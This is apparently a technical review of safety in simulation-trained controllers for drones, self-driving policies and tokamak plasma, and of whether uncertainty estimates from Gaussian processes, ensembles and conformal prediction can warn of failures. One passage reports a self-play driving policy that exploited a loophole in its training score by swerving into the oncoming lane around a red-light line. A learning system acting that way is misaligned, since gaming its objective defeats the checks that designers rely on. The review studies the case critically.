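With the powerful drone's thrust capped at five times its weight, the policy tracked the path very well. With full thrust, it kept the drone stable but never settled at the right height, and its output did not indicate that the vehicle was unfamiliar. This height error is what one would expect from a memory that has learned to recognise only a limited range of vehicles. The result fits premise 2, but a simple check on the height error would also have caught the problem, without an uncertainty estimate.

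The oscillation came from something the team had not varied. On some drones, the velocity measurement came straight from a motion-capture system, and the team suspected that it arrived late. Delays of 10 to 30 milliseconds produced the same oscillation in simulation. The policy relies heavily on changes in velocity to estimate motor strength, so a late signal makes that estimate less accurate. The team largely fixed the problem by adding accelerometer data to the signal. They concluded that differences in firmware and timing matter much more than errors in quantities such as mass, which are also the easiest for engineers to randomize.

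Memory also creates a weakness. If the target suddenly starts to move, the drone's speed relative to it jumps. For a policy trained only to hover, this history resembles that of a drone with impossibly strong motors, or one in stronger gravity. The team foresaw this and also trained on moving targets. A policy without memory would not have had the problem, because it does not use past observations.

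None of these tests ended in a reported crash, but the team avoided some of the conditions most likely to cause one. They pushed five drones, all lighter than 43 grams, beyond the fastest path the drones could follow accurately. They did not push the larger drones as hard because they did not want to crash them, so the policy's limits are best known on the vehicles that would do the least harm.

### Seventeen years without an incident

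*Self-play* means training a policy among copies of itself, and is best known from chess and Go programs. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied it to driving with a simulator called Gigaflow. One neural network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated town. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

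Each road user gets random weights for goals such as avoiding collisions and obeying red lights. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. The network controlling a car receives that car's weights, but not the weights or destinations of the others. The simulator also adds noise to positions and to how vehicles respond.

The Gigaflow policy has no memory, so it can't learn during a drive that the car ahead is erratic. It has to drive in a way that works with every kind of driver it might face. This is domain randomization applied to other drivers' behaviour, and it depends on the designers making the range of behaviour wide enough.

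The policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. One benchmark, Waymax, uses scenes from real Waymo recordings, and the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The team reviewed these collisions and blamed the policy for five. In most of the others, a simulated driver had swerved into the car, or the scene had begun with two road users overlapping.

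In a longer test among copies of itself, the policy averaged 17.5 years and more than 3 million kilometres of driving between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with two figures for human drivers, one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco. The human figures differ by a factor of 33, so how much better the policy looks depends greatly on which roads and crashes are counted.

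A bigger problem with the comparison is the traffic. For this test, the team reduced the noise in how vehicles respond, let the policy act more often and set every road user to put safety first. The 17.5 years were therefore measured in traffic where the same cautious policy controls every road user. The team says that nobody can make claims about the physical world until such a policy has been transferred to it.

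Gigaflow's training also produces something like a danger signal. A second network predicts how well each situation will turn out, and it gives low values to a car that takes a corner too fast or is about to be hit. But it doesn't estimate how far its predictions may be wrong, and they could be mistaken in a situation unlike any in training.

### How self-play drivers fail

A driving policy trained only with copies of itself may learn habits that people don't share. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained a policy by self-play, with a simple score that added one point for reaching the goal and subtracted one for a collision or for leaving the road. The policy collided in 1.0% of test scenes when driving among its copies and in 2.7% when driving among recorded human drivers, where it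 was at fault in 2.1% of scenes.

The team then fitted a small model to 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the policy during training for deviating from that model's behaviour. The at-fault rate fell to 0.7%. The recorded drivers could not react to the car, so these rates may not hold on a real road. But the result shows that designers can reduce failures caused by driving among unfamiliar drivers without estimating uncertainty, which is a small piece of evidence against premise 5.

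A team at the University of Tartu had more serious trouble when it followed the Gigaflow recipe. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two networks on a map of their own city, where they eventually want to put the policy in a real car. On three sets of routes in the CARLA driving simulator, the networks scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99. This was not a strict replication, because the networks were about a tenth of the size, the team had changed the rewards, and Gigaflow had trained on variants of CARLA's own maps.

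Even these modest scores depended on building uncertainty into the simulation at design time. The team multiplied each simulated car's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without that variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little.

Sisask and colleagues reviewed recordings of 110 red-light violations. About 84% came from a mismatch between two sets of rules, in which the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. The other 16% came from a loophole in the training simulator, which represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalizes a car for crossing it. In these cases, the policy steered the car into the oncoming lane and around the end of the line without a penalty.

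The policy also handled priority rules poorly. In 63 test scenes, a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. When a pedestrian was already crossing at a crosswalk, the policy drove across in front of them 15% of the time.

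An estimate of uncertainty about the car or the road would probably not have prevented these failures. The policy had learned to swerve round the red light in training, so the swerve was not a response to unfamiliar conditions. The fault was in the score the designers had written, which also left out stop lines. A warning of unfamiliar conditions might have helped more in some tight turns, where the policy stopped halfway although it had room to continue. The team suspects that such turns were too unlike those in Tartu.

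More recent work has widened the range of hazards in training. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *TerraZero* that Gigaflow's towns had no construction zones, clusters of crashed cars or jaywalking pedestrians. Their simulator adds all of these to real road maps. The resulting policy ranked first on both a standard driving benchmark and a benchmark of rare, difficult situations, without human demonstrations or a fallback planner. This makes the counterargument stronger than it was in 2025, although someone still had to think of each hazard before it could be included in training.

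All these policies receive a ready-made list of the objects around them, which a real car has to extract from its cameras and other sensors. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that drives from images. It had the best overall score among the methods they compared in a photorealistic simulator, but on average it completed only half of each route, with 79% on the easiest routes and 35% on the hardest.

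Companies that put such policies on real roads may not rely on them alone. Plus (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, describes training its planner by self-play and then screening every trajectory it proposes with collision checks and other basic constraints. The description doesn't mention an uncertainty estimate, but it shows that the company wanted checks outside the learned planner even though it has reason to promote that planner.

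### Controlling a plasma

A tokamak is a fusion machine that holds extremely hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Losing control of the plasma can damage the machine. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds, according to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), so a warning from an uncertainty estimate would be useful only if something could respond that quickly.

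In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to train a controller for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. It became one of the best-known cases of a learned policy running an expensive machine. The controller computed commands directly from raw magnetic measurements, whereas conventional systems first use those measurements to reconstruct the plasma's shape and then compute how to correct it.

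*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a follow-up from the same partnership, acknowledges significant drawbacks compared with conventional feedback control. The learned controllers did not shape the plasma accurately enough, left errors that persisted over time, and took too long to learn each new task. The team improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation, cut training time to a third or less, and confirmed the improvements in experiments on TCV. Their aim was accuracy, and these results don't measure how often the controller would lose the plasma.

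A different learned controller has since shaped plasmas precisely on TCV. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) treats the task as a decision problem in which the controller can observe only part of the plasma's state. An exact solution would base each action on the probability of each state the plasma might be in. The paper describes both its own controller and those trained by reinforcement learning as approximations to that solution.

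*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) accounts for uncertainty more explicitly, at design time. Rampdown is the phase in which operators lower the plasma current and end the experiment. The team learned a model of the plasma from TCV data, then used reinforcement learning to find a rampdown that would work across a stated range of errors in that model.

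A successful rampdown doesn't show how much the stated range contributed. To measure that, researchers have to train one controller with the uncertainty and a similar one without it, then run both on the same machine.

### A penalty for disagreement between simulators

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such a comparison. It builds on domain randomization and counts the 2022 tokamak controller among that technique's successes, which means the controller also relied on uncertainty at design time. The paper objects that domain randomization can meet a safety limit in simulation and break it in reality.

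They give a small example, in which a policy has two possible actions and may reach an unsafe state at most 55% of the time. With one choice of numbers, the chances are:

| | In every simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 (earns more) | 55% | 60% |
| Action 2 | 50% | 55% |

Training picks action 1, which earns more and just meets the limit in simulation but breaks it in reality. Adding more simulators of the same kind wouldn't help, because they all share the same error.

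SPiDR makes the policy keep a distance from the limit, and makes that distance larger where the simulators disagree. At each step of training, the program takes the current state and action and computes the next state in n simulators with different parameters. It calculates the variance of each part of the next state, such as each joint angle, and adds these variances together. Calling the total v, it then replaces the ordinary safety cost c with

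c + λ·v

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy has to keep the long-run average of this larger cost within the original limit.

On the balancing robot, two simulators with motor responses of 0.5 and 1.5 would predict next tilts that differ by the size of the command u, so the variance of their predictions is 0.25u². The same term made the cautious controller push less hard, but SPiDR counts it against safety instead of performance. The penalty is 0.36λ for a command of 1.2 and about 0.06λ for a command of 0.5. The team saw a similar pattern in a simulated cart that balances a pole, where disagreement generally grew with the size of the command and was greatest when the pole was nearly upright.

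The mathematical guarantee begins with an upper bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + K × (average gap between simulated and real next states)

K depends on how sharply future costs change with the state, and on how far ahead the policy plans. If the penalty is at least as large as the last term, a policy that meets the limit in simulation must also meet it in reality. Nobody can measure the gap without data from the real machine, so SPiDR uses the disagreement v in its place. The proof that v is a good enough substitute needs several assumptions:

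- The real machine behaves much like the average of the randomized simulators.
- A small change in the state never causes a sudden jump in future costs.
- The state stays within a bounded region.
- The simulators' predictions are spread out by at least some minimum amount everywhere.

The proof depends mostly on the first assumption. Suppose that both simulators of the balancing robot multiply the tilt by 1.5 when the motor is off, but the real robot's tilt grows by a factor of 1.7 because its head is heavier. The simulators make the same prediction, so the variance is zero, but both are wrong. The proof allows for some error of this kind, but the allowance doesn't shrink as the number of simulators grows. In practice, λ has to be large enough to cover this error, and the theory doesn't specify how large that is.

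### The race car and the walking robot

The team tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal among obstacles, and on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow speed and direction commands. The Go1's safety cost was 1 whenever a joint exceeded 75% of its limit, because the robot's legs can strike each other and cause a fall or damage. Each policy trained only in simulation and then had five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

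Plain domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation on both machines but exceeded it by a wide margin on the hardware. SPiDR met the limit on both machines. Despite its extra caution, SPiDR performed the task about as well as plain domain randomization on the walking robot. It did better on the race car, because the policies trained with plain domain randomization drove too fast and often overshot the goal.

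Two simpler remedies did not keep the car within its cost limit. In a simulated version of the task, As and colleagues widened the range of throttle settings in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but policies trained with domain randomization still exceeded the limit. For the real car, they trained policies with a stricter limit than the one the car had to meet. This lowered the cost, but not by enough, and with a limit of zero the training algorithm couldn't find a policy that complied. A stricter limit adds the same margin everywhere, unlike SPiDR, which adds more caution where the simulators disagree.

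This is good evidence that uncertainty can help at design time. Both methods start from a stated range of possible machines, so the comparison is between two ways of using uncertainty. Domain randomization averages over the range, and SPiDR also penalizes the policy for the spread. The difference in results suggests that how a designer uses the range matters as much as having one.

The team also tested RAMU, another training method built to handle errors in the model, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes when it estimates future rewards and costs. On the real Go1, its policies followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial. This also shows that accounting for model uncertainty during training is not sufficient for safe behaviour. It is weak evidence against RAMU itself, though, because the team used its default settings and a single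 simulator with no randomization, which they think is the main reason it failed. On several simulated benchmarks, RAMU did about as well as SPiDR.

"Safe" in these experiments also means only that the average cost stayed within a budget, which allows some violations. The team did not choose λ by theory alone, and they recommend starting with a large value and lowering it in trials on the real machine until the measured cost comes close to the limit. The first trial can be safe if the starting value is high enough, but engineers have to judge that from what they know about their simulator.

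The SPiDR policy, like the one for Li and colleagues' walking robot, no longer has an uncertainty estimate once it is deployed. It can't report that the floor is more slippery than in any of the simulations, so its success is evidence only that uncertainty estimates help at design time.

### What a few trials can and cannot reveal

Small tests are much better at revealing a bad controller than at confirming a good one. Ten trials were plenty to show that something was wrong with RAMU's policies, because a policy that succeeds 12% of the time has less than one chance in a billion of succeeding ten times in a row. The evidence that the two delivery controllers are good is weaker, because a robot that falls in one trial out of ten would still get through ten trials without a fall about a third of the time.

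Repeating the same trial more often would only partly fix this. The race car started from roughly the same place each time, in a room with a motion-capture system that tracked its position. A thousand more runs would give a precise failure rate for that room, but almost no evidence about how the car would handle a wet floor or a worn tyre. RAPTOR's flights were far more varied, so they are better evidence of general ability. Even so, none of the reported flights included a complete motor failure, and a drone that has flown until its battery was empty "many times over" has still flown for only a few hours.

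Simulation has the opposite weakness, because Gigaflow can supply millions of kilometres of driving but only in an environment its designers programmed. Suppose the policy has one incident per 3 million kilometres from causes the simulator includes, and that causes it omits, such as a dirty camera or another driver waving the car through, would add one per 100,000 kilometres on real roads. The combined rate would be one per 97,000 kilometres. Making the policy ten times safer in simulation would improve that only to one per 99,700.

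## Whether uncertainty estimates can be trusted

Policies trained in simulation can fail from causes that their designers left out of the simulation, and a run-time uncertainty estimate is supposed to warn of these failures. Premise 3 of the argument is that such warnings can be accurate enough to act on. Most attempts to produce them use Gaussian processes, ensembles of neural networks or conformal prediction. All three methods produce something that looks like an error bar, but they guarantee very different things, and their assumptions can easily fail while the machine is running.

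### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* predicts an unknown function on the assumption that nearby inputs have similar outputs. The designer chooses a *kernel*, a formula for how similar they are. A common one is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

where the length scale ℓ sets how far the similarity reaches. For every input x, the method then gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). Fisac and colleagues used a Gaussian process to estimate the disturbance on their drone.

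After a single measurement at x₁, with noise of variance v, the formula for the uncertainty is

σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, x₁)²/(1 + v)

Suppose the drone has measured the disturbance once, at a height of one metre, with v = 0.01 and ℓ = 0.5 metres. Then σ is 0.10 at one metre, 0.80 at half a metre and 0.98 at ten centimetres, where it is almost back to its value without any data. The method is attractive for safety because σ grows away from the data. But if the designer had chosen ℓ = 2 metres, σ at ten centimetres would be only 0.44 with the same measurement. The formula for σ also doesn't include the measured value, so as long as the kernel stays fixed, a reading of 0 and a reading of 50 give the same σ.

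Turning σ into a guarantee takes a theorem. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review bounds of the form

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x)

which hold for all inputs and at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The most common version sets

β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where R describes the noise and γ is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed. B is an upper limit on the function's *norm*, a measure of complexity that is high for functions that are large or change quickly.

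An engineer who knows the strongest possible disturbance still can't state B without knowing how sharply the disturbance varies at heights where the drone has never flown. With ℓ = 0.5 metres, a disturbance that changes from +1 to −1 m/s² over two metres of height can have a norm as low as 1.4. If the same change happens within 23 centimetres, the norm is at least 4.5.

Fiedler and colleagues examined how SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for tuning a controller on the real machine, is used in practice. SafeOpt starts from settings known to be safe and uses the lower bound μ − βσ to determine which new ones it may try. Every implementation they knew of had replaced the theorem's β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

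One experiment used 100 random functions with a norm of 10, and 10,000 noisy datasets for each. When β, which scales the width of the uncertainty band, was set to 2, the true function left the band somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so this β must have worked well for many functions and very badly for others. The β in the theorem that guarantees the band's coverage is always larger than the norm, so here it would have been above 10. In 10,000 runs of SafeOpt on one such function, 2,862 tried at least one unsafe setting.

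These functions were artificial, and several teams have successfully tuned real robots with a constant β. But SafeOpt is meant for machines on which no unsafe trial is acceptable, so engineers can't find a good β by trying different values and seeing which ones lead to crashes.

### Attempts to do without the norm

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) consider a known bound on the norm a reasonable minimal assumption and suggest overestimating it when in doubt, though this slows exploration. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) reports that setting the norm too low in SafeOpt led to frequent violations, such as crashes of a simulated lunar lander, while setting it too high mostly led to overly cautious exploration or an early stop. Overestimating is safe only if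 the user already knows roughly how large the norm could be.

The same paper estimates the norm from data instead. In a test on 200 random functions, the estimate was too low twice. That is a good result for a statistical method, but a 1% chance that the guarantee is void is high when a single failure would be very harmful.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) replaces the norm with two limits that engineers use more often, one on the measurement noise and one on how fast performance can change with the setting. Suppose a setting's measured score is 5, the noise is at most 0.2, the score can change by at most 2 per unit, and any score below 3 is unsafe. Then every setting within (5 − 0.2 − 3)/2 = 0.9 units is safe. The method still uses the Gaussian process to choose which setting to try, but not to determine which settings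 are safe.

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, object that engineers usually don't know the limit on the rate of change either. They assume instead that the true function comes from the same distribution as functions a computer can generate. Their program generates many functions that fit the data so far and uses the highest and lowest values at each setting as the edges of a band. By their formula, with 100 settings and one unknown function, about 23,500 generated functions give 99% confidence that the band contains the true function with 99% probability. They tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, which swings from a rotating arm, over 20 rounds without a safety violation. The guarantee holds only if the engineers chose the right distribution, which 20 rounds without a violation can't establish.

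Gaussian processes are also slow. Their computation time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so twice the data takes eight times as long. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* that a common faster approximation usually understates the uncertainty.

### Ensembles

An ensemble needs no kernel. With L networks, the uncertainty estimate is the variance of their predictions:

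u = sum of (prediction − average prediction)²/(L − 1)

No theorem limits the error to a multiple of √u. The networks may all have learned the same mistake, like the two simulators that agreed about the balancing robot and were both wrong.

Ataei and Dhiman trained several methods on 513 noisy points from a curve, with a gap in the middle of the data. They tested the methods both where there was training data and where there was none, in the gap and beyond both ends. The table gives the typical difference between stated and observed probabilities, where 0 is perfect.

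| Method | Inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Network trained to predict errors | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Gaussian process | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| DADEE | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Ensembles did badly inside the range because, with plenty of data, all the networks learn the same average curve. The differences between their predictions shrink towards zero, but the noise in the data remains. An anchored ensemble pulls each network towards a different random set of weights, so their predictions still differ where the data don't determine the answer. A network trained on past errors does badly outside the range, because those errors come only from where there were data. DADEE adds the two estimates together.

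The team then used these estimates in their safety rule, m − ζ − c·σ ≥ 0, on a simulated wheeled robot that circled a couch while learning its own dynamics. Among steps where a safety limit applied, a single network with no uncertainty estimate failed on 24.2%. With the required probability of safety set to 90%, DADEE failed on 0.3% of these steps and the anchored ensemble on 0.4%.

Only part of that eighty-fold improvement comes from uncertainty estimates. When the required probability is 50%, the formula for c gives zero, so σ drops out of the rule. Even at that setting, DADEE failed on only 4.4% of steps and the anchored ensemble on 5.8%, while the single network with an error predictor failed on 21.7%, probably because several networks together predict the robot's motion better than one. Only the further drop from 4.4% to 0.3% can be credited to σ, which is still a large reduction, about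 fifteen-fold.

The calibration scores also predicted safety poorly. The anchored ensemble's overall calibration error was five times DADEE's, yet the robot was about as safe with either method, and slightly safer with the anchored ensemble at the 60% and 70% settings.

Earlier work on image classifiers gave reason to suspect that ensembles help mainly by being more accurate. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates and its robustness to unfamiliar data, and that the diversity of the ensemble's members added little. Control researchers still use ensembles, but often with changes such as anchoring. In the curve test, a plain ensemble was worse calibrated outside the training range than a single network that also predicted its own variance (0.47 against 0.26), and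 only the anchored ensemble was better than the single network. Ataei and Dhiman did not test a single larger network of equal accuracy on the robot, so whether one could match the ensemble there remains open.

### A 40% reduction and its baseline

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, estimate uncertainty from one network. The network is a *safety critic*, which predicts how much safety cost an action will lead to. Their score for an action is

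u = gᵀ(G + δI)⁻¹g

where g lists how strongly each of the network's weights affects the prediction, G adds up the products ggᵀ over a batch of recorded actions, and δ is a small constant. The score is high when the prediction depends on combinations of weights that the recorded actions hardly constrain.

The program uses uncertainty only during training, when it makes the critic more pessimistic where the score is high instead of everywhere. The finished critic still screens actions by their predicted cost, but it doesn't estimate how uncertain those predictions are.

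Bethell and colleagues' main result is about 40% fewer safety violations than with a policy that has no safety mechanism. This figure comes from a task called CarButton1, in which a simulated car has to press a button while avoiding hazards. The average cost during training fell from 9.5 to 6.0, but an ordinary safety critic also reached 6.0, and a uniformly pessimistic one reached 5.6. The uncertainty score improved performance instead, with a reward of 6.4, compared with 5.1 for the ordinary critic and 5.5 for the pessimistic one. The new method had the lowest cost in three of the six tasks.

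In ten runs after training, the car with the new critic completed CarButton1 every time, but its average safety cost was 15.9, about three times the limit of 5. With the ordinary critic, the car had no violations but completed only half its runs. Costs varied so much between runs that ten runs are too few to show which critic is safer.

The team also found that the critic's errors rose fairly steadily with the uncertainty score, and they describe the score as well calibrated. The steady rise shows that the score ranks predictions well, which is enough for deciding where training should be pessimistic, but it doesn't show that the score's values are the right size. Dividing every score by ten would leave the ranking unchanged but make the stated uncertainty far too low.

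### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gets the size right by looking at past errors. It works with any model, including one with no uncertainty estimate of its own. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, describe the standard version. The engineer takes n cases that were not used in training, records the size of the model's error in each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For an error rate of α, the bound is the error at position

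r = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 past cases and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. The next error will be within the bound with probability at least 95%, provided that past and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and in 95 of those it is no larger than the bound. The argument requires no limit on complexity or assumption about the shape of the noise.

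Bounding rare failures takes a lot of data, because r can't be larger than n. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 cases. With exactly that many, the bound is the largest error on record, and with fewer, there is no finite bound. The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. If the cases are independent, there is a 37% chance (0.9999⁹⁹⁹⁹) that the largest of 9,999 errors is too small a bound to keep the true miss rate at or below 1 in 10,000. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 cases.

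A drone that records 50 measurements a second collects 9,999 of them in under four minutes, but they are taken with the same battery, in the same weather and often in the same gust. An engineer learns much less from them than from 9,999 separate flights.

A controller also has to be right many times in a row. Suppose a bound has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step, and a run lasts 1,000 steps. Adding up these chances shows only that the probability of a failure during the run is at most 1, which is true of any probability. If failures were independent, 63% of runs would contain at least one. To guarantee by addition a 99% chance that a whole run has no failures, the engineer would need an error rate of 1 in 100,000 per step, which requires at least 99,999 cases.

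Calibrating on whole runs is more efficient. If the engineer records only the largest error in each run, 99 runs are enough for a bound that holds throughout the next run with 99% probability. The bound will be wider, and the runs themselves now have to be exchangeable.

Even a valid bound can fail more often in the situations that matter most, because its error rate, like a crash rate, is an average over all situations. For example, if a drone spends 10% of its time near a fan, a bound that holds 99% of the time overall may hold only 90% of the time near the fan, if all its failures occur there.

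### A threshold for unfamiliar predictions

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used conformal prediction to set a limit on acceptable disagreement in an ensemble. Their robots use a model learned from camera images to predict the results of their actions, and a safety filter replaces actions predicted to lead to failure.

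This kind of filter depends on accurate predictions. In one simulation, the training data contained no examples of a car entering a certain forbidden area. The model predicted that a car entering it would jump to a safe place, so the filter detected no danger. The new filter also treats a prediction as a failure if the networks in the ensemble disagree about it too much. To exclude ordinary noise, the team measured disagreement as the spread of the networks' combined prediction minus the average spread of their individual predictions. This measure is zero when the networks all predict the same wide range and high when they predict different narrow ranges.

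In a test with a simulated car, the training data were 1,000 drives that never entered the unsafe region. The filter still recognised 95% of unsafe states and wrongly rejected only 7% of safe ones. But its performance depended heavily on the threshold, and raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised to 43%.

A harder test had a simulated robot arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 different starting positions:

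| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Without uncertainty | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| With uncertainty | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

This is some of the best evidence for premise 3, because the two filters learned from the same data and differed mainly in the uncertainty estimate. The estimate cut failures by a third, but a fifth of attempts still failed, and the filter replaced five times as many actions. A variant that did not separate noise from lack of knowledge failed slightly less often (18%), but ran out of time in 28% of attempts. Another variant estimated how common each situation was in the training data instead of using the ensemble's disagreement. It failed in 24% of attempts, so the ensemble had a modest advantage over it.

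The conformal guarantee in this system limits how often familiar situations trigger false alarms, but not how many unfamiliar situations go unnoticed, because the team had only familiar data to calibrate on. Seo and colleagues stress that they guarantee only this one component, not the safety of the whole system.

### How a controller breaks the guarantee

A controller can invalidate a conformal bound by acting on it. Suppose a drone's position errors at 1 m/s are within 10 centimetres 95% of the time, so the planner keeps 10 centimetres away from obstacles. That small margin allows the drone to fly at 2 m/s, where the errors double. If they follow a normal distribution, the same 10 centimetres now covers only 67% of them. The flights used for calibration and the flights made with the bound are no longer exchangeable, although neither the drone nor the weather has changed. If a robot keeps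 learning, there is also the problem that its old errors came from a model it no longer uses.

Adaptive conformal prediction responds by adjusting the error rate after every step:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + η(α − eₖ)

Here α is the target miss rate, αₖ is the rate used to compute the bound at step k, and eₖ is 1 if the bound missed and 0 if it held. With a target of 5% and a step size η = 0.01, each miss lowers αₖ by 0.0095, which widens the bound, and each hold raises it by 0.0005.

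The guarantee no longer needs exchangeability. Over K steps, the share of misses is at most

α + (α₀ + η)/(Kη)

whatever the data do. Starting from α₀ = 5%, that is 5.6% over 1,000 steps. But it is a promise about an average. The 56 permitted misses could all come in one stretch, just after the wind picks up. A long quiet period even makes this more likely, because 400 steps without a miss raise αₖ to 0.25, and the program is then using a bound meant to cover only 75% of errors.

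The method works even less well for rare failures. With a target of 1 in 10,000 and the same η, a single miss pushes αₖ below zero, which makes the bound infinitely wide, and αₖ takes about 9,900 successful steps to return to zero. During that time, no action can pass a check that uses the bound. A smaller η would avoid this, but the bound would respond more slowly to a real change.

Zhou and colleagues tested two adaptive versions in simulation, with 100 runs for each kind of noise. A wheeled robot whose controller ignored the noise hit the obstacle in every run, and a drone with the same kind of controller completed 40% to 45% of its runs. With either adaptive version, both machines completed every run. Their new version, which allows different margins above and below the prediction, let the wheeled robot pass closer to the obstacle; the smallest gap was about 0.3% of the obstacle's radius.

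The results show that making some allowance for noise is much better than making none, but they are weak evidence about distribution shift. In the condition labelled "time varying", the simulator picked one of two noise distributions at random at every step. This is equivalent to sampling from a single fixed mixture of the two, so the noise distribution never changed. Also, even 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 3%.

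### Changes that the inputs do not show

Gaussian processes and ensembles mostly measure how unfamiliar an input is, but some dangers don't change the inputs. Suppose the balancing robot has recorded thousands of steps with a motor response of 1, and then damage lowers the response to 0.2. The model's inputs, tilt and command, look the same as before. A Gaussian process fitted to the old data still gives a small σ, and the networks in an ensemble still agree closely, but the predictions are badly wrong.

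Comparing predictions with outcomes does reveal the damage, as in adaptive conformal prediction and the check that kept Fisac and colleagues' drone out of the fan's air. But the warning comes only after the model has been wrong at least once, so, like implicit adaptation, it can't help if the first mistake is fatal. An input-based estimate can provide a warning in advance, as Seo and colleagues' filter did with the forbidden area, but only if the danger looks different from the training data.

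Premise 3 is therefore true for some dangers and false for others. Uncertainty estimates can help detect unfamiliar inputs, and simulated robots that used them failed less often. How many failures they need to prevent depends on the alternative. In the delivery example, the monitor and the fallback together had to prevent 63% of Controller A's failures before A became a better choice than the slower Controller B. Seo and colleagues' filter prevented about half of the robot arm's failures. None of these experiments comes close to showing that the estimates are accurate enough for failure rates like 1 in 10,000, and the conditions that worry safety engineers most have the fewest cases to calibrate on.

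Even a good uncertainty estimate can also be hard for a controller to follow. When the robot circling the couch was so uncertain that no action satisfied the safety rule, Ataei and Dhiman's program retrained its model. If that didn't help, the program scaled down the uncertainty estimate until some action satisfied the rule.

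## Turning a warning into a safe action

The couch robot's difficulty is relevant to premise 4, that a controller, or something attached to it, can turn a warning into a safe action in time. This depends on when it intervenes, how often it intervenes needlessly, and what action it substitutes.

### When to intervene

Intervening is worth the cost when

probability of failure × loss from failure > cost of intervening

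If crashing a delivery drone is 10,000 times as bad as slowing it down, the drone should slow down whenever the probability of a crash is above 1 in 10,000.

A probability estimate therefore has to be accurate around that level. If the program estimates the risk at 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, the drone keeps its speed and accepts an expected loss of 10 to avoid a loss of 1. Errors at much higher risks hardly matter, because the drone should slow down whether the risk is 5% or 50%. But accuracy is harder to check near the threshold than at higher risks, because engineers would have to observe about 100,000 moments with a stated risk of 1 in 10,000 to see ten failures.

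### One real danger in 106 alarms

Many monitors give only an alarm, not a probability. Suppose that 1 moment in 10,000 is dangerous, meaning that it leads to a crash unless something intervenes. A monitor catches 95% of dangerous moments and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million moments there are:

- 100 dangerous moments, of which the monitor catches 95
- 999,900 other moments, in which it raises 9,999 false alarms

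Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or about 1 in 106. Safe moments are so common that even a 1% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. If the program checks for danger 20 times a second, it raises a false alarm every five seconds on average.

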